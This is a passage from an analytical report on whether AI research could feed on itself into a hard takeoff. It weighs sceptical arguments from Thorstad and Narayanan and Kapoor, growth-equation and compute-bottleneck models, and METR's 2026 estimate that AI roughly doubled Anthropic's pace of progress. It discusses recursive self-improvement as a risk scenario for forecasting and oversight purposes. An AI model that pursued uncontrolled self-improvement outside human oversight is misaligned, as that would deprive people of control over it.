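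Nobody yet knows whether competition would survive a strong feedback loop. Suppose one company is six months ahead when its AI starts to make research ten times as fast. When its rival reaches the same point six months later, the leader will have made five years of progress at the old pace. Hanson's argument depends on ideas reaching rivals faster than this, and a company can slow their spread by keeping its best methods and models to itself.

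### Growth that has to continue

The philosopher David Thorstad grants more than many sceptics do. Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, accepts for the sake of argument that general intelligence is a coherent idea and that machines may approach the human level. His objection is to what happens next:

1. An intelligence explosion, as its main defenders describe it, would make AI orders of magnitude more intelligent than people.
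2. To get there quickly, AI's intelligence would have to grow at an accelerating rate through many rounds of self-improvement.
3. Growth like that usually slows down, so the claim starts with a low probability and needs strong evidence.
4. The leading philosophical defences, by David Chalmers and Nick Bostrom, do not supply that evidence.
5. So nobody should place much confidence in an intelligence explosion.

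The second step requires very fast growth. If intelligence doubled every two years, a thousandfold increase would take twenty years, which is too slow to count as an explosion. In Bostrom's model, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, passes a thousand times its starting level within 17.9 months, and approaches infinity at 18 months.

For the third step, Thorstad points to cases where fast growth stopped. World population rose from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975, and a famous 1960 model projected that it would reach infinity in 2026. It is now about eight billion. Research tends to slow down too, because people find the easy ideas first. A billion dollars of drug research, adjusted for inflation, produced more than forty approved drugs in the 1950s and less than one in the 2000s. Thorstad doesn't think AI researchers would escape this, since the problems get harder no matter who works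 on them.

Bottlenecks also slow progress. If engineers can speed up nine-tenths of a process without limit but can't speed up the rest, the whole process becomes at most ten times as fast. Better hardware requires mines, factories and power stations, and the best transistors are already only about ten times as wide as an atom. More computing power may also improve ability less than people assume. Thorstad cites evidence from chess, Go, weather prediction, protein folding and the modelling of oil reservoirs, where exponential growth in computing power brought only linear gains in performance.

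Chalmers argued in defence that any increase in intelligence brings at least a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. His example was Alan Turing, whose fairly small advantage over an average person made the difference between designing a computer and designing nothing important. Thorstad replies that this is a single case from the beginning of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available. It is weak evidence that the hundredth round of improvement would go as well as the first. Many people may also have been more intelligent than Turing without being able to design a computer.

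Bostrom's defence is more mathematical:

rate of improvement = optimisation power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the amount of skilled effort that goes into improving the AI, and recalcitrance is the effort required for one more unit of intelligence. If the AI does the work, optimisation power can rise in proportion to its intelligence. If recalcitrance stays constant, the AI's intelligence then grows exponentially. If recalcitrance instead falls in inverse proportion to intelligence, an AI that is twice as intelligent improves four times as fast, and each doubling takes half as long as the one before.

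To support his claim of falling recalcitrance, Bostrom supposed that AI had been doubling in capacity every 18 months under roughly constant effort. Thorstad objects that the effort behind Moore's law, the regular doubling of transistors on a chip, rose eighteenfold between 1971 and 2014. He also objects to treating capacity as intelligence. Transistor counts grew 33 million-fold in fifty years, but few people would say that computers became 33 million times as intelligent.

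The objection about effort is weaker than it looks, because recalcitrance in Bostrom's sense still fell steeply for hardware. While effort rose eighteenfold, the number of transistors on a chip rose more than a millionfold, so each additional transistor took far less effort even though each doubling took more. Thorstad's case therefore has to rest on the gap between hardware and intelligence, and on how much progress research effort produces in AI itself, which is an empirical question.

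The evidence for linear gains also depends on the choice of scale. Every extra 400 points of chess rating multiplies a player's odds against a fixed opponent by about ten, so a steady rise in rating is an exponential rise in odds. Thorstad challenged defenders to find a plausible measure of performance that grows exponentially. METR's time horizon, published the following year, is a candidate, though the length of a programming task is not obviously a measure of intelligence either.

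I think the best reply to Thorstad is that the first step doesn't describe what present forecasters expect. Chalmers imagined a machine as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. The AI Futures Project sets a far lower threshold for superintelligence, which must exceed the best humans by twice the gap between them and the median professional. Thorstad allows that diminishing returns may not seriously threaten research that goes only "a hop, skip or a jump" beyond current knowledge. Even in his bottleneck example, progress could be fast enough to cause an upheaval, because research at ten times its old speed would fit a decade of progress into a year.

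Thorstad thus has a good case against being confident that AI will reach godlike intelligence, but a weaker one against a hard takeoff in the looser sense. His detailed criticisms address arguments from 2010 and 2014. The December 2025 AI Futures Model allows for improvements getting harder to find, and some of its simulations still produced such a takeoff.

Nothing that happened by late 2026 tests Thorstad's main claim. He accepts that early research can speed up for a while, and he doesn't say when the slowdown should begin, so a year or two of acceleration can't refute him.

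El Louadi (2025), in *Humanity in the Age of AI*, made a riskier claim, which has held up less well. He wrote in November 2025 that there were no signs of self-accelerating progress and that experiments in self-improvement levelled off after one or two cycles. His evidence of diminishing returns included a fall in yearly gains on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, from 16.1 points in 2021 to 3.6 in 2025, while research spending rose severalfold. But MMLU scores cannot exceed 100%, so the gains had to shrink as scores approached that limit. Within a year of his article, METR estimated that Anthropic had sped up, mostly because of AI. El Louadi is still right that nobody has seen a sustained self-improvement loop that runs without people.

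### Ability in the laboratory and power in the world

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, and Sayash Kapoor compare AI to electricity and the internet. They expect it to transform the economy, but over decades, because a new ability has little effect until people turn it into products, learn to use them and reorganise their work around them. This argument would hold even if AI's abilities improved rapidly. Narayanan's slides, also titled *AI as Normal Technology*, illustrate these stages with programming. Language models are the invention, an AI code editor is a product, and individuals making simple apps are early adopters. Software that everyone can tailor to their own needs would come last.

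Each stage can only go so fast. Narayanan and Kapoor give examples in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025). Almost a year after ChatGPT gained models that reason at length before answering, fewer than 1% of its users were using them on any given day. About 12% of American doctors said in 2024 that they asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis, up from 11% the year before. Air traffic control still runs on technology from the middle of the last century, although the harm from not modernising it is obvious. The usage figures describe an earlier generation of AI, but malpractice law and hospital procedures can still slow the adoption of better models.

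On this view, many limits on AI's power depend on what people permit it to do and what they connect it to, so AI can't overcome them just by improving its own design. Whether a new model is impressive or disappointing is therefore not evidence about how gradual change will be.

But an intelligence explosion could happen without any of this adoption. An AI company can invent a system and have its own researchers use it without first persuading hospitals, courts or air traffic controllers to do so. Anthropic's employees reported a steep rise within seven months in how much AI helped their work, so even if they exaggerated, adoption there was not taking decades. Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, likewise told a conference of AI researchers that their field was the first to face the question of how to adapt.

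Narayanan and Kapoor reply that building powerful AI faces outside bottlenecks, as deploying it does. Their claim about building matters most for a hard takeoff, but they have said much less about it than about adoption.

Luuk has modelled one such bottleneck, the time that experiments take. In his simulations, an agent chooses hypotheses and tests them. Its intelligence, β, is the chance that it picks the best available hypothesis instead of a random one. If a fraction r of the hypotheses would bring an improvement, the chance of a successful test is β + (1 − β)r. With r at 0.1, an agent with β = 0.9 succeeds 91% of the time and an agent with β = 0.1 succeeds 19% of the time, so the more intelligent agent is 4.8 times as fast. As good hypotheses become rarer, this ratio rises towards 9.

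Intelligence doesn't shorten the tests in this model. When each test took 100 times as long, as physical experiments might, even an agent that always chose correctly needed 902 units of time instead of 9.4.

The ceiling comes partly from Luuk's model, in which even the cleverest possible agent can only pick the right test every time. Real researchers also invent cheaper tests and run many at once. Luuk accepts that the bottleneck is weaker for purely digital work, and AI research is mostly digital, although it still has to wait for chips and for large models to train. Slow experiments are therefore a strong reason to doubt that AI could quickly master biology or manufacturing, but a weaker reason to doubt that it could quickly improve itself.

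Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. If either prediction fails, it could count against them. Scott Alexander objected that there is no reason evolution would have brought human forecasting anywhere near the limit of what is possible. Narayanan and Kapoor answered that human ability includes training and tools, and that forecasting, unlike chess, gains little from huge amounts of computation. A fair test would compare AI with a trained team using simple software over many events. Beating a few individual forecasters wouldn't be enough, so it is safest to treat the forecasting prediction as untested. The persuasion prediction is harder to test because the experiment would involve talking people into harming their own interests.

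Their broader expectation, that 2027 would look pretty much like 2025, still seems about right for most workplaces outside software. They also point out that Kokotajlo's 2021 predictions for the years up to 2026 were "eerily accurate" about the technology but mostly wrong about its effects on society. This supports their distinction between ability and impact. But it also means that Kokotajlo has a good record on ability, which is what matters for an intelligence explosion inside a laboratory.

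Narayanan and Kapoor's 2025 statement that the field was nowhere close to recursive self-improvement has held up less well. They still see large gaps, and their *At a glance* lists an August 2026 essay arguing that AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research. But in July Narayanan said that people should take recursive self-improvement seriously, and that the normal technology framework holds "unless and until" something like it breaks the pattern. He added that he was not losing sleep over it, because no laboratory achievement would suddenly put everyone out of work. He may be right about jobs, but a laboratory could have a superintelligent system while nearly everyone else was still employed.

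The two had already conceded that their thesis is more likely to be wrong if AI achieves recursive self-improvement, and that if they are wrong, they will probably be entirely wrong. According to a comment on *Is AI as Normal Technology a misnomer*, Narayanan also said that he would significantly change his assessment if a fairly general personal assistant worked out of the box in 2025 or 2026. AI agents can now do long jobs on a computer by themselves, which is at least close to that description.

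### A slow takeoff and a distant one

None of these four arguments gives much reason to think that human-level AI is far away. Christiano's smooth takeoff could even finish before an abrupt one would. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* explores the case for wanting AI to arrive early and then develop slowly. Kokotajlo thought the opposite combination, a late start followed by a very fast takeoff, was possible.

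In Persuasion's *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn't All That Revolutionary* (2026), Narayanan says that AI's large effects will take decades, not months or years. He means the time between AI gaining an ability and society feeling the full effects. A company could build superintelligence in 2030, and the economy could take until 2060 to absorb it. That would be slow change in Narayanan's sense, but it could still include a hard takeoff within the next ten years.

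Two people can also reach the same probability for opposite reasons. Anna, from the earlier example, gave human-level AI an 80% chance of arriving within ten years and a 10% chance of then taking off in under a year, which makes 8%. Another forecaster, Carla, might instead give it a 10% chance of arriving in that time and an 80% chance of then taking off in under a year, which also makes 8%. If human-level AI arrived next year, Anna's probability of a fast takeoff would rise to only 10%, and Carla's to 80%.

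## Whether AI research can feed on itself fast enough

Anna's 10% and Carla's 80% reflect different views on whether each improvement will come faster or more slowly than the last once AI does the research that improves AI. Good's verbal argument is compatible with either view. Economists and AI forecasters have tried to find the answer with an equation that takes only school algebra to follow, borrowed from economic growth theory.

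### The exponent r

Let A stand for the level that AI has reached, and dA/dt for the speed at which A is rising at a given moment. The equation is:

dA/dt = kA^r

The constant k sets the overall pace, and the exponent r sets how much the speed of progress depends on the level already reached. Doubling A multiplies the speed by 2^r.

If r is exactly 1, doubling A doubles the speed at which it grows. A then grows exponentially, and every doubling takes equally long. If r is below 1, doubling A less than doubles the speed, so each doubling takes longer than the one before. If r is above 1, each doubling takes less time than the one before. Infinitely many doublings then fit into a finite time, and the curve approaches a vertical asymptote. Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects A to become infinite. Something would stop the process first, and the equation describes only the growth before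 that point.

In general, each doubling takes 2^(1−r) times as long as the last. If the first one takes six months, the totals are:

| r | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Five doublings (32-fold) | Ten doublings (about 1,000-fold) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 0.87 | 23 months | 35 months |
| 1 | 1 | 30 months | 60 months |
| 0.8 | 1.15 | 40 months | 121 months |

With r at 1.2, the first five doublings last 6, 5.2, 4.5, 4 and 3.4 months, and the asymptote comes after about 46 months.

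The value of r matters more the longer the process runs, but over a few doublings the starting pace matters at least as much. If the first doubling took one month instead of six, every time in the table would be a sixth as long, and even with r at 0.8 the first five doublings would take less than seven months. So progress that is slowing down could still produce a hard takeoff in the looser sense, if five doublings, a 32-fold improvement, are enough to get from human level to far beyond it.

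If A measures research speed, the AI Futures Project's ratios can be converted to values of r. Doublings that each take 0.7 times as long as the last correspond to an r of about 1.5, and doublings that each take 1.2 times as long correspond to an r of about 0.74.

### Duplicated effort and harder ideas

Nothing in the equation explains why r should have one value and not another. For that, Ord and others start from a model of innovation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995:

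dA/dt = δ × L^λ × A^(1−β)

L is the amount of research labour, and δ is a constant for how productive each researcher is.

The exponent λ (lambda) measures how much researchers duplicate each other's work. Doubling the number of people working at once makes progress 2^λ times as fast. That is twice as fast if λ is 1, which means no work is duplicated, and 1.74 times as fast if λ is 0.8.

The exponent β (beta) measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β were zero, a fixed staff could improve A by the same percentage every year. If β is 0.6, each doubling of A cuts that percentage by about a third.

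With a fixed human staff and any β above zero, then, percentage growth slows down. AI can change this because better AI also means more researchers. Suppose that AI does all the research and that A measures its efficiency, so that when A doubles, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers. If C is the computing power they run on, L equals C × A. Putting this into Jones's equation gives:

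dA/dt = δ × (CA)^λ × A^(1−β) = (δC^λ) × A^(1+λ−β)

If the number of chips stays fixed, δC^λ is constant and takes the place of k. The exponent is then r = 1 + λ − β, which is above 1 exactly when λ is greater than β. With λ at 0.8 and β at 0.6, r is 1.2. Each doubling of A doubles the number of AI researchers, which multiplies the percentage growth rate by 1.74, but new ideas also become harder to find, which divides it by 1.52. Growth is then 1.15 times as fast, so the next doubling takes 0.87 times as long.

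Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, illustrate the same contest with a simple example. One AI researcher writes one paper a month, and two papers double efficiency, so after two months the same chips can run two researchers. If the next doubling takes six papers and the one after that 18, the doublings last 2, 3 and 4.5 months, and progress keeps slowing. If they take three papers and then 4.5, the doublings last 2, 1.5 and 1.1 months, and efficiency in the example approaches infinity eight months after the start. Ideas get harder to find in both cases, but progress accelerates only if the work needed for a doubling grows more slowly than the workforce.

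Davidson and several other authors use r for a different quantity, the number of times software doubles when the total research ever put into it doubles. In Jones's terms this is λ ÷ β. Like the exponent, it is above 1 exactly when λ is greater than β, but away from that threshold the two numbers differ. With λ at 0.8 and β at 0.6, the exponent is 1.2 and Davidson's quantity is 1.33. With λ at 0.4 and β at 0.2, the exponent is still 1.2 but Davidson's quantity is 2. For clarity, this report keeps r for the exponent and calls λ ÷ β the return to research.

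In this derivation, A measures the number of copies of a researcher but not how clever each one is. Ord therefore calls the result an efficiency explosion and treats it as something of a lower bound, because AI could also work on becoming more intelligent. But a million copies of an AI that can't choose good experiments may not help much. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) separates these two kinds of progress. In its model, a 1% technical advance lets the same chips do more AI research and also shrinks the share of research tasks that only people can do. Since the tasks depend on one another, extra copies add little while people must still do some of the tasks.

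### How short the loop can get

The growth equation treats improvement as continuous, so every small gain helps immediately. In practice each round of improvement takes time, and Ord shows that this generation time changes the mathematics a great deal.

Each turn of the loop adds a finite amount, so there can be an asymptote only if infinitely many turns fit into a finite time. The generation time must therefore shrink towards zero, and it must do so fast enough. If the turns take a year, half a year, a quarter of a year and so on, they never take more than two years in total. But if they take a year, half a year, a third of a year, a quarter of a year and so on, the total grows without limit, and there is no asymptote.

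Ord proves that an asymptote occurs exactly when the generation times add up to a finite total and the improvements add up to an infinite one, so even enormous improvements can't produce an asymptote if generation times shrink too slowly.

Suppose A starts at 1 and each turn of the loop adds A² to it. If every turn takes the same time, A goes from 1 to 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and then about 3.3 million. This growth is super-exponential, meaning that it eventually overtakes any exponential, but A is still finite on every date. If A instead grows continuously at a rate of A², it becomes infinite after one unit of time. Ord thinks it very unlikely that anyone could bring the time per turn arbitrarily close to zero, so he regards super-exponential growth without an asymptote as the default whenever returns are high enough for acceleration.

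This is a good reason not to expect a literal singularity, but it hardly counts against a takeoff of months. With a generation time of two months, the example above passes three million in ten months. Ord also imagines monthly growth of 10%, then 20%, then 30%. If that pattern lasted a year, A would rise about 310-fold without an asymptote. A process with an asymptote can also be slow. If the first turn takes a year and the nth takes 1/n^1.01 years, infinitely many turns take about a century in total.

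Whether a takeoff could happen within months depends on how short the generation time gets before it stops shrinking. If it stops at six months, only two generations fit in a year, and each would have to bring an enormous gain. Ord's examples range from decades for a successor to today's most advanced chip-printing machines, to months for better methods of training a model from scratch, to seconds for changes to the software that surrounds a model. The very short loops improve only a small part of what makes AI good at research, so they would probably run out of gains quickly while the model itself stayed the same. A hard takeoff in the strict sense, within days, is therefore much harder to defend than one within a year.

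Ord finds it quite plausible that progress will start at a human pace, accelerate as automation shortens the loop, continue at a steady but much faster exponential pace once the loop can't get any shorter, and finally level off. Progress would be super-exponential only while the loop is getting shorter, although most of the gain could come after that.

### Estimates of the return to research

Researchers can estimate the return to research before AI takes over the work, by comparing how fast software has improved with how fast human research effort has grown. *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) does this for five kinds of software. The chess interval below is a rough calculation from the standard error.

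| Software | Central estimate | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Chess engine | 0.83 | 0.6 to 1.1 |
| Computer vision | 1.4 | 0.8 to 2.4 |
| Reinforcement learning | 1.6 | 0.5 to 3.7 |
| Solvers for logic problems | 3.5 | 1.3 to 6.9 |
| Linear programming | 1.1 | 0.2 to 3.1 |

Four of the five central estimates are above the threshold of 1, but the one with the best data, for the chess engine Stockfish, is below it. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* explains why the Stockfish data are better. Stockfish's developers estimate how much each change improves its play and record how many tests they run on proposed changes, so there are detailed series for both output and effort. For each of the other fields, the researchers had only one average growth rate for efficiency, which they compared with the number of people publishing on the subject.

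The estimates also measure somewhat different things. An explosion in the number of AI systems doing research requires AI that takes less compute to run, but the computer vision figure measures progress toward AI that takes less compute to train, and the reinforcement learning figure measures progress toward AI that learns from less data. Still, all of these returns are much higher than the 0.25 to 0.32 that economists have estimated for the American economy as a whole. A feedback loop is more likely in software than in most industries, but the returns to software research could be above or below the threshold for an explosion.

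Eth and Davidson are more confident. They start from much the same figures and add one for algorithms in general. The efficiency of these algorithms on large problems improved by a median of 28% a year while the number of programmers grew by about 7%, which suggests a return of about 4. They then argue that efficiency figures understate progress because they leave out the improvements companies make after a model's main training, which might double the return, and entirely new abilities, which might double it again. Their best guess is a return between about 1 and 4.

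Much of that confidence comes from the two doublings, which are rough judgements. Applying both to the chess estimate would raise it from 0.83 to 3.3, changing the forecast from a fizzle to a rapid explosion. Adjusting upward may be right, since a model that can do something new has clearly improved even if it is no cheaper to run. But nobody has measured the size of the adjustments well enough to justify a result that depends on them.

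The return also has to fall eventually, because there is a limit to how intelligent an AI can be on a fixed set of chips. Eth and Davidson argue that this limit is probably far above human level. They estimate that a person's brain performs about 10^24 operations while the person grows up and learns a profession, roughly a hundredth of what companies were using to train the largest models in early 2025. If the estimate is about right, training could still become much more efficient.

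Their examples show how much the return matters. They suppose that software doubles in a month when AI first automates all AI research. With a return of 3, and no waste from duplicated effort, the next doublings take 19, 12, 7.6 and 4.8 days. With a return of 0.7, they take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days. Progress slows in the second case, but software still improves about 30-fold in ten months, which they put in the same range as total AI progress at the time they wrote.

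In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), Davidson and Thomas Houlden used such inputs to estimate probabilities. If AI fully automates AI research, they give about a 60% chance that software improvements would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one, and about a 20% chance that they would compress more than ten years into the same time. Three years of progress might not be enough to take AI from human level to far beyond it, so the chance of a hard takeoff in the looser sense could lie anywhere between those figures, or somewhat outside them.

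These probabilities depend on how far software can improve before it reaches its limits. The modellers estimated this by interviewing people and asking others to review the results. In a reply to a reader, one of them agreed that the true uncertainty about those limits is far wider than the range in their simulations, and that a wider range would give more weight to extremely dramatic explosions. If the lower end of the range also moves, early stops should get more weight too.

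### Whether chips would hold it back

All of these estimates come from years when computing power was growing fast. If most past progress came from having more chips to experiment on, a large number of automated researchers with no new chips would achieve much less than their number would lead us to expect.

Economists describe this with the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), which measures how easily one input can replace another. If σ is above 1, researchers can make up for scarce chips by thinking harder and choosing better experiments. If σ is below 1, each input needs the other, and even unlimited labour can raise progress only to a ceiling. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, worked out what an explosion would require with a fixed number of chips. In Jones's terms, the conditions are:

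| Labour and computing power | Condition for an explosion |
|---|---|
| Can replace each other well (σ above 1) | λ is greater than β |
| In between (σ equal to 1) | λ × labour's weight in research is greater than β |
| Need each other (σ below 1) | β is below zero, so ideas get easier to find |

The earlier example, with λ at 0.8 and β at 0.6, passes the test when σ is above 1. If σ is 1 and labour has half the weight, it fails, because 0.8 × 0.5 is 0.4, which is less than 0.6. If σ is below 1, it passes only if β is negative. Whitfill and Wu consider that fairly implausible, because human researchers alone could then have set off an explosion.

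AI progress could still speed up sharply for a while if σ is below 1. Economists have estimated a σ of 0.7 between labour and capital in American manufacturing. Davidson calculates in *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* that if AI research is similar, and labour and compute have equal weight, unlimited labour would make progress about six times as fast as today. Progress would slow again as ideas became harder to find, but until then three years of progress could take six months. A bottleneck of this strength rules out making ten years of progress in one year, but it doesn't rule out making three.

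To estimate σ for AI itself, Whitfill and Wu collected data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Computing power became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay over that period. If companies respond to such a change by shifting strongly towards computing power, the two inputs must be good substitutes. This approach gave a σ of 2.58, which made an explosion look possible.

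But the experiments researchers need have grown along with the models. A test that was informative for a small model may reveal little about one a thousand times larger. Whitfill and Wu therefore ran another version of the analysis, counting how many experiments a company could afford to run at the scale of a leading model. These experiments became more expensive relative to pay, but companies still spent a growing share of their money on them. The estimate of σ fell to −0.10, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra researchers add nothing without extra experiments.

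The data aren't good enough to show which of these versions is right. There are only 27 observations, and the authors had to assume, from one press report about OpenAI in 2024, that every company's research computing was always one third of its training computing. The estimates of σ would not change if the true fraction was different but constant, but both could be wrong if it changed over time. The estimate near zero could be badly wrong, because the assumption implies that every company could run the same number of leading-size experiments every year.

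Which version to use depends on how well small experiments predict large ones. Eth and Davidson note that OpenAI predicted some of GPT-4's properties from models trained with less than a thousandth of the computing power. More efficient software also reduces the computing power each experiment needs, and AI researchers could catch bugs before a test starts and stop it as soon as the result is clear. But if the company uses its efficiency gains to train larger models, an experiment near the size of the latest one will still need as much computing power as before.

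Companies face a similar choice about training time. A fourfold gain in efficiency could let a company train an equally good model in a quarter of the time, or a better one in the same time, but it can't get the full benefit of both. Shorter training runs would reduce Ord's generation time but also make the gains in each generation smaller.

The number of chips is also growing, so software doesn't have to sustain the acceleration alone. In early 2025 *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* estimated that chips available for running AI were increasing about 2.5-fold a year while AI became about ten times cheaper to run, which together would let the population of AI researchers grow 25-fold a year. Epoch AI finds accelerating growth likely if companies automate research and add chips at the same time. But new chips need factories and power stations, so growth that depends on them could support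 a takeoff over several years more easily than one over a few months.

### The strength of the loop in 2026

In July 2026, according to METR's *Notes*, Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham presented a new paper that approaches the problem without assuming a formula for how people, AI and chips combine. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, follow one improvement around the loop and ask whether it comes back larger or smaller. Progress accelerates without extra human labour or chips if:

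return to research × response of research to AI ability × response of AI ability to efficiency > 1

Each term is an elasticity, the percentage by which one thing changes when another changes by 1%. The paper uses 1 for the return to research, because algorithmic efficiency and research effort had both been roughly tripling each year. It measures AI ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. With ability defined as the exponential of the index, the last term is about 6.5, so tripling efficiency adds about seven points to the index.

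The middle term then has to exceed 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 0.15, which means each extra point on the index must make AI research about 15% more productive. Seven points would then roughly triple research effort, just enough to triple efficiency again. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so switching from 4.7 to 4.8 would need to make Anthropic's research 15% more productive.

A rough estimate is 9% per point, which comes from spreading the fourfold uplift that Anthropic's staff reported over the 16 or so points that the company's best models had gained since February 2025, when AI brought engineers little measurable benefit. That puts the loop's strength at about 0.56, well short of 1. The true average may be lower, since the uplift is self-reported and applies only to labour. But the effect of each point has been rising, so the latest points may have a much larger effect than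 the average.

The return to research is just as uncertain. One of the estimates that Cunningham and colleagues list is that algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold a year instead of threefold. If research effort still triples each year, the return is then about 2.1 and the threshold falls to about 7% a point, which the 9% estimate already exceeds. But if the productivity gain is twofold instead of fourfold, the loop falls short again. OpenAI also reported that the share of its research computing used for AI coding rose 100-fold within six months, and if research effort is now growing much faster than threefold a year, the return may be below 1. The calculation is useful mainly for identifying which numbers matter, and is poor evidence that the loop is safely below the threshold.

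A loop might also pass the test only for a while. AI is likely to be better at improving some parts of a system than others. Once those parts require almost no resources, the others become a bottleneck of the kind Thorstad described, and progress slows again. Cunningham and colleagues call this a growth spurt. A spurt could still matter a great deal if it lasted long enough to take AI well beyond human level at research.

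Whether such a spurt would amount to a takeoff also depends on which abilities improve. The loop needs AI that is good at finding better algorithms, a task whose results a computer can check. Progress on that task could accelerate without a similar acceleration in messier work. Ord similarly argues that an AI with an infinite METR time horizon, a measure of A, would be perfectly reliable on the kinds of task in the test but could still lack creativity or the ability to learn on the job.

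There is also some evidence that better algorithms need more computing power to be useful. Gundlach and colleagues, whose work Cunningham and colleagues discuss, found that algorithmic progress had been faster for large models than for small ones. If new methods help only at ever larger scale, automated researchers with a fixed set of chips would keep finding improvements that their company couldn't yet use. But researchers may have found methods suited to larger models because their companies were building such models. With no new chips coming, automated researchers would have a reason to look for methods that don't require larger models.

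### What would settle it

Ho and Whitfill argue in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025) that past data are too weak, and the models fitted to them too unreliable, to settle the question. *Modeling a constant compute automated AI R&D process* reports the same difficulty with its most important unknown, which nobody can yet measure and which has no historical analogue. Erdil and Besiroglu's intuitions also differ most from the AI Futures Project's on this unknown.

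AI companies could supply much of the missing information. To estimate the return to research, Cunningham and colleagues want to know how much computing power went into each model since 2024, and how companies divide research spending between staff, experiments and running AI systems that do research. Nobody outside the companies has data on how much they spend running these systems. That share of spending indicates how much the companies think an additional AI researcher is worth.

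The effect of better AI on research should be measured with a randomised trial. A company could randomly give some teams its newest model and others the previous one, then compare their progress on real research problems. Unlike a survey of how productive people feel, this would estimate how much a given gain in AI ability adds to research progress. That estimate is needed to calculate whether AI research can feed on itself fast enough for a hard takeoff.

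To find σ, a company could randomly vary how much labour and how much computing power its teams get. If doubling the researchers achieves little, doubling the chips achieves little, and doubling both achieves a lot, neither input can easily replace the other. Such an experiment would be expensive, so Cunningham and colleagues suggest running it with AI labour instead of human labour, or asking research managers what they would expect from each change.

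Ord also proposes that leading companies report their generation times, especially for training models from scratch and for the reinforcement learning that follows. A steady fall from six months to two would be an important warning even if the gain per generation stayed the same.

No finite series of measurements can prove that growth is heading for an asymptote, because that depends on what happens arbitrarily far along the curve. Forecasting a takeoff only requires knowing whether progress would keep accelerating for another five or ten doublings. The hardest part is that full automation could give a company hundreds of times more research labour per chip than it has ever had, and σ might be different at that ratio. A company could test this on a small scale by giving one team a hundred times its usual AI labour and no extra chips for experiments.

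## Whether the acceleration has already begun

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) looked for the feedback loop at Anthropic by studying how fast the company was improving its models and how much of that speed came from AI. The study ran from 12 August to 29 October 2026 and was published in November. Anthropic gave METR data on training methods, computing power, staffing and spending on AI agents, along with internal surveys, about 15 interviews and test scores for unreleased models. METR had to infer the cause of any speed-up from this evidence, because there was no randomised trial in which some teams worked without AI.

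### A steeper line

The main public evidence is a graph of Anthropic's models on the company's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) explains how such an index works. A single benchmark is useful only for a while, because early models fail nearly all of it and later ones pass nearly all of it. The method therefore estimates each model's ability and each benchmark's difficulty together, which puts models on one scale even if they never took the same test. It makes no assumption about how ability grows over time, so a bend in the line comes from the scores.

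METR found that Anthropic's scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Based on all the evidence, METR's best guess is that the pace has doubled, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. This estimate applies to well-specified tasks and compares the pace with that of March 2024 to October 2025.

The unreleased models matter a great deal to this question because, as Zvi points out, someone who looks only at public models can argue that Anthropic took one big step with Claude Mythos and otherwise kept to its old pace. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, three of the unreleased models finished training between July and October 2026. Anthropic's earlier estimate, published with its Haiku 5.5 model, was 1.7. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) attributes METR's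 higher figure to the newer models.

Toby Ord thinks a one-off jump in ability explains much of the apparent acceleration, according to Rodriguez in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* He objects that Mythos came from a much larger training run, and larger runs tend to bring such jumps. With the jump accounted for, the line shows progress only about 1.4 times as fast. METR repeated its analysis with other statistical methods, other benchmarks and some models left out, and nearly always got a figure close to 2. These checks guard against an unusual result from one model, but leaving out Mythos would not remove Ord's jump if the later models are equally large. The safety researcher Buck Shlegeris has a better reply. He says the scores were the part that Anthropic allowed METR to publish, not the main reason for METR's conclusion.

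### From a faster pace to its cause

The increase in Anthropic's computing power from 2025 to 2026 can't by itself explain the acceleration, because computing power was also growing during the slower period. For computing power to explain it, that growth would have had to speed up, and METR, which had the training figures, was confident that this was not the cause.

*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), a paper by Anthropic's chief science officer, partly supports this. It reports that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. But a reply to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) notes that Mythos, the model Ord's objection is about, could be an exception.

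Hiring, new data or a research breakthrough could have started the acceleration, but Rodriguez reports that METR did not think these factors could explain why it lasted. The timing also fits AI as a cause, since the acceleration began around the time Claude became able to write code for hours without help.

METR guesses that AI caused about 80% of the increase in Anthropic's pace of progress. If the pace doubled, other causes account for the remaining 20% of the increase, so without AI Anthropic would have progressed at 1.2 times its old pace. AI then made its progress 2 ÷ 1.2, or about 1.7, times as fast, which is the factor that Lifland and colleagues used. If the pace actually rose to only 1.3 times its old level, the same 80% share gives a factor of about 1.2, and if it tripled, the factor is about 2.1.

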